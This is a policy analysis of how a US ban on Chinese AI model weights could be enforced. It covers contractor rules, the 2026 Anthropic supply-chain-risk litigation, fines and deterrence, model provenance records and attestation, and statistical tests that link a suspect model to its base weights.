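Part A of the section, in force since August 2019, forbids agencies to buy products or services that use the banned equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology. Part B, in force since August 2020, forbids agencies to contract with a company that uses such equipment, even in systems unrelated to its government work. A company that mows lawns at an Army base could therefore lose the contract over a Huawei router in its own office. But Part B doesn't apply to subcontractors, so a firm hired to repair the mowers could have a Huawei router in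 its office.

Section 889 also requires contractors to make a reasonable inquiry, but not an audit, in almost the same words as the later clause. They must report banned equipment within one business day, compared with three under the DeepSeek order.

Part B was hard to introduce on time. The government published the rules in July 2020, a month before they took effect, and industry groups asked for a delay. The Director of National Intelligence gave the Pentagon a temporary waiver for low-risk purchases until the end of September. Agency heads could also grant a company a one-time waiver, expiring no later than August 2022, if it listed its banned equipment and submitted a plan to remove it. This condition is useful because it tells the agency what banned equipment the company has.

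Compliance was poor even in the government's own online catalogs. A 2023 audit by the General Services Administration's inspector general found that the agency's contractors were still offering banned equipment. The agency had relied on contractors to certify their own compliance, its automated screening missed prohibited items, and it had not acted firmly enough against repeat offenders. It also had no process for warning agencies that had already bought the equipment. In 2021, TechCrunch and the surveillance trade publication IPVM used public purchasing records to show that at least three agencies had bought products from Lorex, a camera brand that Dahua then owned, so an official checking only for the name Dahua would have missed them.

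Few public prosecutions or penalties rest on Section 889 alone. In the best-known related case, prosecutors in 2019 charged Aventura Technologies, a New York company, with fraud and unlawful importation for allegedly selling Chinese surveillance equipment to the military as American-made. Neither charge depends on Section 889. According to the complaint, a member of the Air Force had noticed Chinese characters on the screen of an Aventura body camera. The supplier had left a trace that its customer happened to see, as Cursor did with its unedited model name.

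Banned cameras are easier for agencies to detect than banned weights would be, because a camera is a physical object, its chips have markings, and someone has to install it. If self-certification still let banned cameras into government catalogs, it is likely to miss renamed models more often.

Replacing equipment on the open market also required money. A separate program at the Federal Communications Commission pays smaller telecom carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the commission approved $4.98 billion in costs, so it could pay only about 40% of them. Many carriers asked for more time. Congress covered the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after setting up the program.

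The subsidy also helped the government find banned equipment, because carriers had to list what they had to claim the money. A fine gives companies a reason to hide it. A government that badly wanted to find prohibited weights in private products could offer to pay part of the switching costs for companies that disclosed them by a deadline, though companies might then add a prohibited model to claim the money.

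### Whether the Anthropic ban covered all of a contractor's business

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to ban the American AI developer Anthropic, with a reach similar to Part B's. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. According to the declaration, as quoted in Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

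Taken literally, the ban as first announced would have prevented an aircraft maker from letting its marketing staff use Claude for a civilian brochure. The formal decisions of early March were narrower. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, an older defense procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the resulting order, in which the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

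Anthropic sued in two courts, as the two laws require. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin asked whether the government could have enforced Hegseth's original declaration against all commercial activity. According to Lawfare's account of the hearing, the government's lawyer replied that he couldn't give a categorical answer and that the older statute covered only certain procurement actions. Mayer Brown reports that the government acknowledged in court that its designation under the supply chain act doesn't bar commercial use outside covered defense work.

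A broad ban still has a practical advantage, because a rule that covers the whole company is easier to check than one that depends on which project a programmer has open. A contractor's employees may use the same coding assistant for an airline and for the Navy. The objection is that a broad ban makes a company choose between the Pentagon and a supplier it uses for unrelated work, which punishes the supplier far more than losing the government's own purchases would. Congress accepted that effect for Chinese telecom equipment when it passed Part B of Section 889, but Hegseth had no comparable law for Anthropic.

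On August 27, Judge Lin held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Hegseth's "secondary boycott", the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, exceeded his statutory authority. She also found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The government had given its whole rationale in a four-page memo and had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after the military had installed them. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose penalties this broad.

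On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The supply chain act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, and that no hostile motive was required. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a review of each system. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the words around "manipulate" describe hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review suggests that a cloud provider that can cut off a customer for not paying might qualify for designation under that reading.

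The two rulings do not conflict on how far the ban reaches. The appeals court upheld a ban on Anthropic's products in defense work but did not revive the ban on all commercial activity. Under current law, a defense contractor may keep using Claude in work for its other customers.

Even within a single company, it is still unclear whether the standard clause covers a personnel or accounting system that only indirectly supports a defense contract, or company-wide software with Claude built in, according to National Law Review. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects case-by-case answers in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Some contractors may stop using Claude altogether because separating the two kinds of work costs more than switching. Without anyone ordering it, the ban would then have much of the reach that Judge Lin ruled unlawful.

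Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. When he wrote on November 20, the court had not announced a decision, and the designation under the supply chain act remained in force.

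Contractors struggled to certify that they didn't use Claude, even though a company usually has an account or invoice to check if it uses Claude. Companies that run downloaded weights often have neither.

### Copies already in private hands

The DeepSeek order does not apply to private companies or individuals, so Congress or a regulator would have to restrict the model itself to reach their copies. A sales ban is the more familiar method. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from that September, from updating it. People who already had the software could lawfully keep using it, but they had good reason to stop because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates on new viruses. A downloaded model keeps working just as well without updates, so an order aimed only at its developer would leave existing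 users with little reason to replace it.

The alternative is to punish users. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and commentators pointed out that people could face up to 20 years in prison under it for downloading DeepSeek. Police would have trouble enforcing such a law because running the weights offline creates no internet traffic that would reveal the user.

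It would also raise free speech objections. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government could answer that people don't read DeepSeek's weights to learn its ideas, and that it is regulating what the file does. Another appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2001, when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

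In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American users. The Court relied on TikTok's collection of data about those users. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's own service, but not on an offline copy of its model, which collects nothing for the company. A ban on possession would have to rest on the weaker claim that the weights contain hidden flaws. A president acting alone would face another obstacle, because the main emergency powers law doesn't allow restrictions on importing "informational materials". In 2020 a judge relied partly on that exception to block the first attempt to ban TikTok.

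### The companies that could enforce a ban

A government can put legal duties on the companies between a model and its millions of users instead of pursuing the users themselves. Each of those companies controls only some uses of the model.

A model hub could delete DeepSeek's files and any upload whose description names them. This would stop casual downloading and inconvenience companies whose systems fetch the model automatically. The hub can also find exact copies by comparing hashes. Fine-tuning changes the hashes, so if someone uploads a fine-tuned version under another name, the hub needs an honest description or a test of the weights to identify it.

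Cloud hosts have more control over heavy commercial use, because running a trillion-weight model for thousands of customers takes expensive computers that most companies rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could easily withdraw the Chinese models they offer as ready-made services. A ban is harder to enforce when a customer rents bare machines and loads its own files, because the cloud company would have to inspect what the customer runs. Many customers, including banks and hospitals, pay for assurances that it won't do this.

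App stores could remove DeepSeek's app, but that wouldn't affect an American app that runs DeepSeek's weights on a server and shows users only the American company's name. Payment firms could stop processing payments for DeepSeek's paid service, or for a website that sells access to its models, but the weights are free to download.

Payment firms can still put a good deal of pressure on a hub, but users may move the banned models elsewhere. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from its payment processors. Users had saved many of these models, and in July the news site 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

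A ban on DeepSeek could be counterproductive if it pushed users to less safe sources. If the large American hubs delete the weights, a determined user can still get them from a foreign site or a file-sharing network, which may not scan uploads for malicious code or check that a file is what its name suggests. The user could end up with a copy that a stranger has altered, making a backdoor more likely than before. A ban would still reduce the number of users, since many wouldn't bother to look elsewhere. Whether it reduced the overall risk would depend on how many of the remaining users were doing sensitive work.

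Complying with a ban would also take companies time and work. DoorDash estimated that replacing a deeply embedded model would take up to six months. Its engineers would have to rewrite instructions, repeat tests and retrain any adapters, because an adapter made for one model generally doesn't work on another. A company with a good replacement ready might need only an afternoon. Switching is therefore hardest for the companies that adapted a model most thoroughly, which also have the most to gain from hiding it.

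### Limits on particular uses

A narrower rule can target the data or the task. Justice Department rules that took effect in April 2025 and apply to private companies already restrict transactions that would give China or other named countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. A hospital that sent thousands of patient records to DeepSeek's servers could violate these rules, while one that ran the weights on its own machines and sent nothing abroad would normally have no such transaction. Fedasiuk's similar proposal for federal contractors also depends on where the data goes.

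The Commerce Department's 2025 rule on connected cars covers software that performs a specific task, automated driving. Starting with model year 2027, carmakers may not sell cars in the United States if that software comes from companies tied to China or Russia, and they must file declarations that they comply. The rule exempts open-source software if people can read and modify its entire source code, unless a company has altered it for its own use without sharing the changes. Open weights probably wouldn't qualify, since they aren't readable source code.

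A rule of this kind would apply to a manageable number of companies. There are a few dozen large carmakers, and regulators already inspect their products. The same approach could cover models that control power stations or write software for hospitals, while leaving a shop free to use Qwen to sort its reviews. Regulators would still need evidence of which weights a product contains, but they could demand it from hundreds of companies instead of millions. The rule would miss a model that moved from an unregulated task to a regulated one within a company, for instance when a programmer uses an office coding assistant to fix a power station's control software.

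### How large a penalty would have to be

Even a narrow rule needs a penalty that makes hiding the weights unprofitable. Suppose, for illustration, that a prohibited model saves a company G = $2 million a year and that inspectors have a p = 10 percent chance of discovering it. A company that cares only about money gains from breaking the rule unless the expected penalty is larger than the saving:

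p × F > G, so F > $2 million / 0.10 = $20 million.

A saving of $2 million is realistic for a heavy user. At the late-2025 prices given earlier, switching from a closed American model at $3 per million tokens to a Chinese one at 50 cents would save a company that much on 800 billion tokens. If a company that is caught must also hand back the $2 million, the fine needs to exceed $18 million to deter it, because the company keeps its saving only in the 90 percent of cases when it isn't caught.

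Inspectors aren't the only people who might find the weights. If each of several groups has its own independent chance of discovering them, the combined chance is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The percentages in the table are invented to show how the penalty changes.

| Who might discover the weights | Combined chance | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, when the company hides the model well (2%) | 2% | $100 million |
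| Inspectors (10%) | 10% | $20 million |
| Inspectors and customers (another 10%) | 19% | $10.5 million |
| Inspectors, customers and rivals (another 10%) | 27% | $7.4 million |
| All of these and a whistleblower (another 25%) | 45% | $4.4 million |

A company that is caught can also lose customers. If discovery would cost it another $3 million in business, the fine in the last row only has to exceed $1.4 million. But customers may not care. Cursor's users learned within a day that Composer 2 came from Kimi, and Anysphere built the next version on the same base.

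Whistleblowers are likely to matter most, because the engineers who chose the base model know what it is. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers, or $3 million to $6 million of a $20 million recovery. This gives people working on federal contracts a strong incentive to report violations. A company that uses prohibited weights only for private customers hasn't defrauded the government, so a ban that also covers private sales would need its own reward scheme.

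Discovery also has to lead to a penalty. If the authorities could prove only half the cases they discovered, the $20 million fine would have to double to $40 million to deter as much. A startup with $5 million in assets can't pay either amount, so raising the fine would not deter it any more. And if a company doesn't know what its supplier used, the fine can only influence whether it asks.

Fines are even less likely to deter individuals. Suppose a hobbyist saves $200 a year by running a prohibited model at home and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $2 million to outweigh the savings, and an American court would be very unlikely to uphold it.

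## Records that trace a model's origin

A contractor making a reasonable inquiry searches only the information it already has. It can find a banned model only if someone in the supply chain recorded where the weights came from and passed the record on. Some records are claims, such as a supplier's statement that it built its model on Meta's Llama. Others show integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the file since a particular party signed it. A few can show descent, meaning that a developer made one model from the weights of another. An agency enforcing the order against DeepSeek needs evidence of descent whenever a product contains anything other than an exact copy of a DeepSeek model.

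The table shows what each method can establish when it works as intended.

| Method | Claim | Integrity | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or base-model tag | Yes | No | No |
| AI bill of materials | Yes | Only if it lists file hashes and someone signs it | Only as a claim |
| Hash | No | Yes, against a published value | Only for an exact copy |
| Signature | Only who signed | Yes | No |
| Repeating a conversion | No | Yes | Yes, for that step |
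| Hardware record of training | No | Yes | Yes, for the steps it covers |
| Hardware record of the model on a server | No | Yes, for the running model | No |

### What uploaders disclose on Hugging Face

An uploader to Hugging Face describes a model in a model card, a page of text whose header holds machine-readable tags. The tags can name the license, the training datasets and the base model. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose tags name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its base, so a buyer can trace it to Meta's model. But the uploader fills in the tags and can leave them blank or enter the wrong base. Even an accurate tag can omit part of a model's history. SuperNova-Lite's developer also distilled it from a much larger Llama model, which the base-model tag does not name.

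Of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 29.6 percent carried a base-model tag and 7.1 percent named a training dataset, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). Some uploaders who left the base-model tag blank had trained their models from scratch, and others were only trying out the site, so a buyer can't tell from a blank tag whether the uploader was hiding a parent model.

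In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps among 317,133 language models. The license entry was empty for more than half of the models, as was the entry for the method used to derive the model. The researchers trained classifiers to fill the gaps from a model's tags and its configuration file, which software needs to load the weights. The predicted entries increased the number of parent-to-child chains they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788.

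That is useful for studying the ecosystem but much less so for enforcing a ban. The classifiers predict how someone derived a model, for example by fine-tuning or merging, but do not identify an undisclosed parent. They also rely on files that the supplier controls. Suppliers sometimes leave a more direct clue in those files by accident. Ajibode and colleagues give the example of a model called rockchatbot, whose configuration file still contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. A supplier who wanted to hide the parent could delete that line in a text editor.

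For prominent models, a researcher can also read the developers' technical reports. *Model Maps* (2026) used such reports to draw ancestry maps by hand for 15 model families, covering popular models from 13 organizations. Nobody could do this by hand for two million uploads, and most obscure derivatives have no technical report.

### What disappears when a model enters an application

Information about a model also often disappears when developers build the model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed license labels through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. The chains covered 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one of the three items had no declared license. Licenses written for AI, which may forbid uses such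 as surveillance, carried over in only 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a license of their own, 314 had dropped StarCoder's license.

A license label doesn't reliably show where a model came from. An application's developer may reasonably put a different license on their own code, so a changed label doesn't prove that anyone broke the model's terms. A copyright notice is more useful to an enforcer. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which requires anyone who shares a copy to keep a notice that names DeepSeek. If every supplier complied, a buyer who received the weights could search the accompanying files for that name.

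Few suppliers comply with terms of this kind. *Permissive-Washing* found that only 5.75 percent of applications kept a compliant notice from the model they used, even when the model's developer had supplied one. Most developers had not, since 95.8 percent of the models labelled with MIT or a similar license lacked the license text. By contrast, 74.2 percent of GitHub applications included both the license text and a copyright notice for their own code. Application developers evidently know how to document their own code but rarely pass on a model's documentation. The notice wouldn't help with the Treasury's chatbot in any case, because a company that runs R1 on a server and sends out only text hasn't given its customer a copy of the model.

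Both studies cover popular, public projects whose developers declared their training data. Those developers may be either more or less careful than average, as Jewitt, Li and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages can't be applied directly to closed commercial products, because a legal department may check the licenses for those and outsiders can't verify the result.

### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials puts this scattered information into a standard form. Manufacturers have long used such parts lists, and software companies adopted them to find every product containing a faulty component. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the main software formats include SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. Both have added fields for models and datasets. CycloneDX has a section for a component's ancestors,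 and SPDX can link two entries as ancestor and descendant.

Suppose a vendor has fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1. An accurate bill of materials would list the finished model and its ancestor, R1, each with its hash, and describe the fine-tuning. An agency could then search thousands of these files for "DeepSeek" in minutes.

US guidance on ordinary software is less suited to derived models. The Commerce Department's 2021 minimum contents for a software bill of materials include each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. In August 2025 CISA proposed adding a hash and a license for each component. A program's dependencies are usually separate pieces of software, such as libraries. A fine-tuned model doesn't contain a separate copy of its parent, so a vendor could list the finished model with a correct hash and not mention that it was derived from a DeepSeek model. Guidance for AI would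 have to explicitly call for vendors to list a model's ancestors.

An AI bill of materials takes very little effort to produce. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) filtered 2,942,466 Hugging Face models to those with more than 100 downloads, then used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 of them from their model pages. Their average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and none scored above 68.7. A license appeared in 73.14 percent of the files and training datasets in 39.35 percent. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22 percent, contained anything beyond placeholder text.

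Some of the gaps probably exist because the generator never fills in certain fields. Several, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 files. A more serious problem for anyone enforcing a ban is that a vendor could get a high score without disclosing which weights it started from. The score gives a fifth of its points for required format fields such as a serial number, and none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues tabulated identifies the parent model.

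### Hashes and signatures

A file's hash changes completely if anyone alters a single byte. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), citing the House committees' findings, reports that DoorDash uses hashes to check the model files it downloads. If the hash of a downloaded Qwen file matches the one Alibaba published, DoorDash has the exact file Alibaba released. An agency could also compare the hashes of files on a contractor's server with those of DeepSeek's releases.

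A signature also identifies who is vouching for the file. Under the Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, the signer hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. *Sentry* (2025) describes the package that accompanies a model signed this way, which includes the signature and a certificate or public key for checking it. The buyer recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and verifies the signature.

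NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalog, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. Red Hat's signing software comes with an add-on that can check the signature before a model starts, but an operator must mark which jobs it covers.

Hashing takes little computing time. A terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Organizing signatures is a bigger burden, because every fine-tune or quantization produces a new file that needs its own hash and signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. Often a different company makes each change.

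### A banned model under a new name

Suppose a supplier called Larkfield downloads R1, whose files have the hash H₁. It fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations and saves the result, which has the hash H₂. Larkfield signs the new files with its own key and publishes them as Larkfield Assist, leaving the base-model tag blank. A federal contractor then examines the product.

| Check | Result | What the contractor learns |
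|---|---|---|
| Compare H₂ with the hashes of DeepSeek's files | No match | This isn't an exact copy |
| Verify the signature | Valid | Larkfield signed these files, and nobody has changed them since |
| Read the base-model tag | Blank | Nothing |
| Read the bill of materials | Name, version, supplier and hash all correct | What Larkfield calls its product |

Every check worked properly, and Larkfield made no false statement, but the contractor still has no sign that the model came from DeepSeek. Larkfield didn't need to fine-tune R1 for long, because changing one weight or converting the file to another format would have changed the hash.

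The contractor could have learned the model's origin if Larkfield had signed a statement during the fine-tuning that listed H₁ as the input and H₂ as the output. But the statement alone would not have established the origin, because Larkfield could have listed the hash of Meta's Llama as the input instead. To establish descent, someone other than Larkfield has to repeat the fine-tuning and get the same result, or trustworthy equipment has to record it as it happens.

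### Repeating the step

Quantization is the easiest change to repeat because it is a calculation on existing weights and needs no further training. If an independent party quantizes the published weights with the same settings and the result has the same hash as the file being checked, that is very good evidence that the file came from those weights. Software engineers already use this approach. The volunteers who maintain Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have made more than 96 percent of its packages reproducible in continuous tests.

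Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular file format for running models on ordinary computers. None of the 198 repositories that contained a suitable file recorded everything their checking procedure required. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available somewhere, but the publisher hadn't recorded the compiler settings and other details of the machine that did the conversion.

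Those details matter because computers round in slightly different ways. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. This difference can change the scale the software picks for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they could reproduce one. When they also supplied the right rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven exactly on a common type of processor.

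One compiler setting made the results match across the machines tested, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, the developers of the main conversion program had not made it the default. Publishers could close much of this gap with little effort by using the setting and recording a few lines of text.

Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat. The checker would need the supplier's training data, the exact order of the examples and enough computing power to run the training again. Graphics processors also add numbers in varying orders, so two runs with the same data and settings can end with different weights. A checker might be able to afford to repeat Larkfield's fine-tune, but repeating Cursor's training of Composer 2 would cost about as much as the original training.

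Repeating a step also confirms only a relationship that someone has already suggested. An agency can check a vendor's claim that it quantized an approved Llama model, but if the vendor names no parent, the agency would have to guess one. These records are therefore much more useful under an allowlist, where a vendor must prove that its model comes from approved weights and an agency can refuse a model with no record. Under a denylist such as the DeepSeek order, a missing record isn't evidence of a violation, so a vendor may be better off keeping no records.

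### Records made by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't secretly read or alter the work inside it. The hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that is supposed to stay inside the chip. An outsider can check the signature on this record, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificate.

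*PAL\*M* (2026) sets out what such a record should cover. For a training run, it lists the model's architecture, training data, settings and tokenizer (the component that divides text into pieces) as inputs, and the trained model as the output. It defines a similar record for fine-tuning and quantization. If Larkfield had fine-tuned R1 under such a system, the record could have tied H₁ to H₂ without anyone having to trust Larkfield or repeat the fine-tuning.

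Another system, *Training Witnesses* (2026), records the individual training steps. A developer wraps its model and training code in the system's software. The record is too large to keep on the training machine, so the software sends it to an outside verifier during training. These are still research systems. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking a model through its whole life, leaves coordinating secure hardware across several training machines to future work, though developers train large models on thousands of processors at once.

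A supplier can also choose when to start recording. Larkfield could fine-tune R1 on an ordinary computer, load the result into secure hardware under the name "Larkfield base" and record one more short round of training. Every signature would be valid, so a verifier would have to trace the record back to random starting weights or to a known public file, and treat any other starting point as unknown. Distillation would also be hard to detect. The record can include a hash of the training text, but a verifier couldn't tell from the hash that DeepSeek's model had written the text.

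Hardware records of which model a server is running are closer to everyday use. In the protocol from *Attestable Audits* (2025), secure hardware compares the model's hash with an earlier record and stops if they differ. Otherwise, it signs a statement linking the model to each question and answer. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a similar certificate for each answer. An auditor would check the hardware's certificate, the signature, the system software, the hash of the weights against the vendor's published list, and finally the hash of the answer.

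Such a certificate would show the Treasury that its chatbot was running Larkfield Assist but not where Larkfield got the weights. It would be more useful to China's internet regulator, which wants to know whether a chatbot is running the model whose filing number it displays. The regulator could keep the hash of the filed model and compare it with the certificate, without needing to trace the model's origin.

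Requesting a new hardware signature for every answer is slow, so the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses one attestation for a whole batch. The hardware can also attest once to an ordinary signing key, which then signs later records more quickly.

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates this kind of attestation "near-term". Google and Amazon already rent out secure computing environments, but neither offers attested answers through its main service for using AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not document such a feature. The paper estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. That would be too late for the DeepSeek order, which is already in force.

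A vendor that runs its own servers also has physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys and forge attestations. An agency would therefore have more reason to trust a record from a large cloud company's data center than one from a machine in the vendor's own office.

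### The House committees' proposal

The chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, included the AI bill of materials in their November 2026 report, which makes 12 recommendations. The House Homeland Security Committee's published copy groups some of them under the heading "Know What Is Running". The AI bill of materials would support more than the chairmen's proposed ban for federal systems and contract work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they also want Chinese-developed models removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and recipients of federal cybersecurity grants barred from spending the money on those models.

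The proposal would help most with suppliers that are honest but uninformed, because every company would have to name the base model and so would ask its own supplier. Anysphere, for example, would have had to tell a federal customer that Composer 2 came from Kimi. EU rules on genetically modified crops already impose a similar requirement, under which each seller notifies the next in writing.

Requiring suppliers to name the base model in a contract would also make concealment riskier. Larkfield could leave a voluntary tag blank without lying, but under such a contract it would have to disclose R1, make a false statement or give up the sale. A false entry would give prosecutors and whistleblowers a clearer case under the False Claims Act. A supplier that didn't know the base model could write "unknown", and the agency could then decide whether to accept that answer based on what the program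 does, such as sorting mail or writing code.

Vendors can object that a detailed bill of materials would expose trade secrets. A company may have spent months testing base models before choosing one, and competitors would like to know which it picked. The objection is much stronger for training data and settings, which could help a rival reproduce the product, than for the name of the base. Anysphere's competitors learned within hours that it had used Kimi K2.5, but they didn't get the data or the training methods that turned it into Composer 2. Secrecy may also benefit a vendor by letting customers believe it built the model itself, but the government has little reason to protect that belief.

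An agency could meet most of the objection by requiring only the ancestors and their hashes, and by keeping the file confidential. Giving the parent's hash instead of its name would not hide the parent's identity, because anyone can download R1, compute its hash and see that the two match. Secure hardware could eventually give stronger protection. The quantization procedure in *Attestable Audits* lets a developer prove which model it converted without showing the weights to the verifier. A similar procedure might confirm that a parent is on an approved list without naming it.

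Vendors can still lie in a confidential filing. A vendor could easily enter "Llama" instead of "R1", and the file would still be valid in SPDX or CycloneDX. As the earlier calculation showed, a fine must be very large to deter a company that is unlikely to be caught, and a required declaration would do little by itself to help an inspector find the weights. The requirement could even put honest vendors at a disadvantage, since a vendor that admitted using a Chinese base model would lose a contract that a lying competitor could keep.

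The declaration would still give inspectors a specific claim to test. If Larkfield named Llama as its base, an inspector could use a statistical provenance test to compare Larkfield Assist with Llama, and ask for an explanation if the two appeared unrelated. Without a declared base, the inspector would have to compare the product with every banned model, and even if none matched, the test might have missed a match.

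## Tests that detect prohibited weights in a product

To check which base model a vendor has declared, an inspector needs evidence from the finished model. A provenance test compares this suspect model with the one it may come from. DeepSeek's weights are easy to download, but access to the suspect model is harder to get, and the level of access determines which tests are possible. With the full weights, an inspector can compare the two models number by number. With output probabilities, the inspector can see the probability the suspect model assigned to each possible next token. With text alone, the inspector sees only the tokens it produced.

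### Who can get which kind of access

A federal agency is in the best position to run these tests because it can make access to the weights a condition of the sale. If the product runs on the agency's own machines, the weights are already there, although the vendor may have encrypted them. If the vendor runs the product, the agency has to add a contract term that lets its testers examine the weights, because the standard clause on supply chain orders requires only a reasonable inquiry.

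A prime contractor usually buys access to an interface, so it can run text-based tests without asking permission. It can also negotiate for probabilities or weights, probably more successfully with a small software company than with a large cloud provider. An outside researcher can download the full weights of any model on a public hub. For a commercial product, the researcher can usually only open an account and read the answers, though some interfaces also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens.

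### Comparing the weights

Full weights give the strongest evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that two models began training from separate random weights. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. A tiny p-value means the models are almost certainly related.

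Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which compute intermediate values. The random starting weights determine which unit computes which value, so if two companies train their models separately, unit 17 in one has no particular connection with unit 17 in the other. A fine-tuned model normally keeps the arrangement of units in the model it was made from.

The researchers pair each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that fit best overall. They then measure how closely the pairs follow the same order:

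r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. If every unit pairs with its own counterpart, each d is zero and r is 1. For independent models, r is close to 0. The researchers convert each layer's r into a p-value and then combine the p-values.

The researchers tried this test on 21 models (210 pairs) with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. The p-value was negligible for all 69 related pairs. Comparing Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave ordinary p-values, between 0.16 and 0.88. The test also linked Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. It did not falsely link two models that the team trained on the same data from different random weights.

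Llemma, one of the related models, was derived from Llama 2 through a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of what Meta used for Llama 2 itself. It is the closest case in these experiments to a product like Composer 2. But Cursor's retraining was much heavier relative to the base model, and Kimi K2.5 has about 15 times as many weights as Miqu.

This version of the test requires both models to have the same architecture. For models with different architectures, Zhu and colleagues run the same text through both, pair up the units twice using two different parts of each layer, and check whether the two pairings agree. The result has no mathematical guarantee, but it behaved as a p-value should on 141 unrelated pairs of models and was almost zero for every related pair. The test also works on parts of a model. The team used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta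 had cut down to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. In principle, an inspector could recognize Kimi's layers in the same way, even in a product with new layers added.

However, a model can be related to a prohibited model without being derived from it. If an American vendor fine-tuned Llama directly, its model would share an ancestor with the models DeepSeek made from Llama, and the test would give a tiny p-value. A match with Llama also does not rule out derivation from one of DeepSeek's models. To distinguish the two cases, an inspector would have to subtract the original Llama weights from both the vendor's model and DeepSeek's, then check whether the remaining changes have anything in common.

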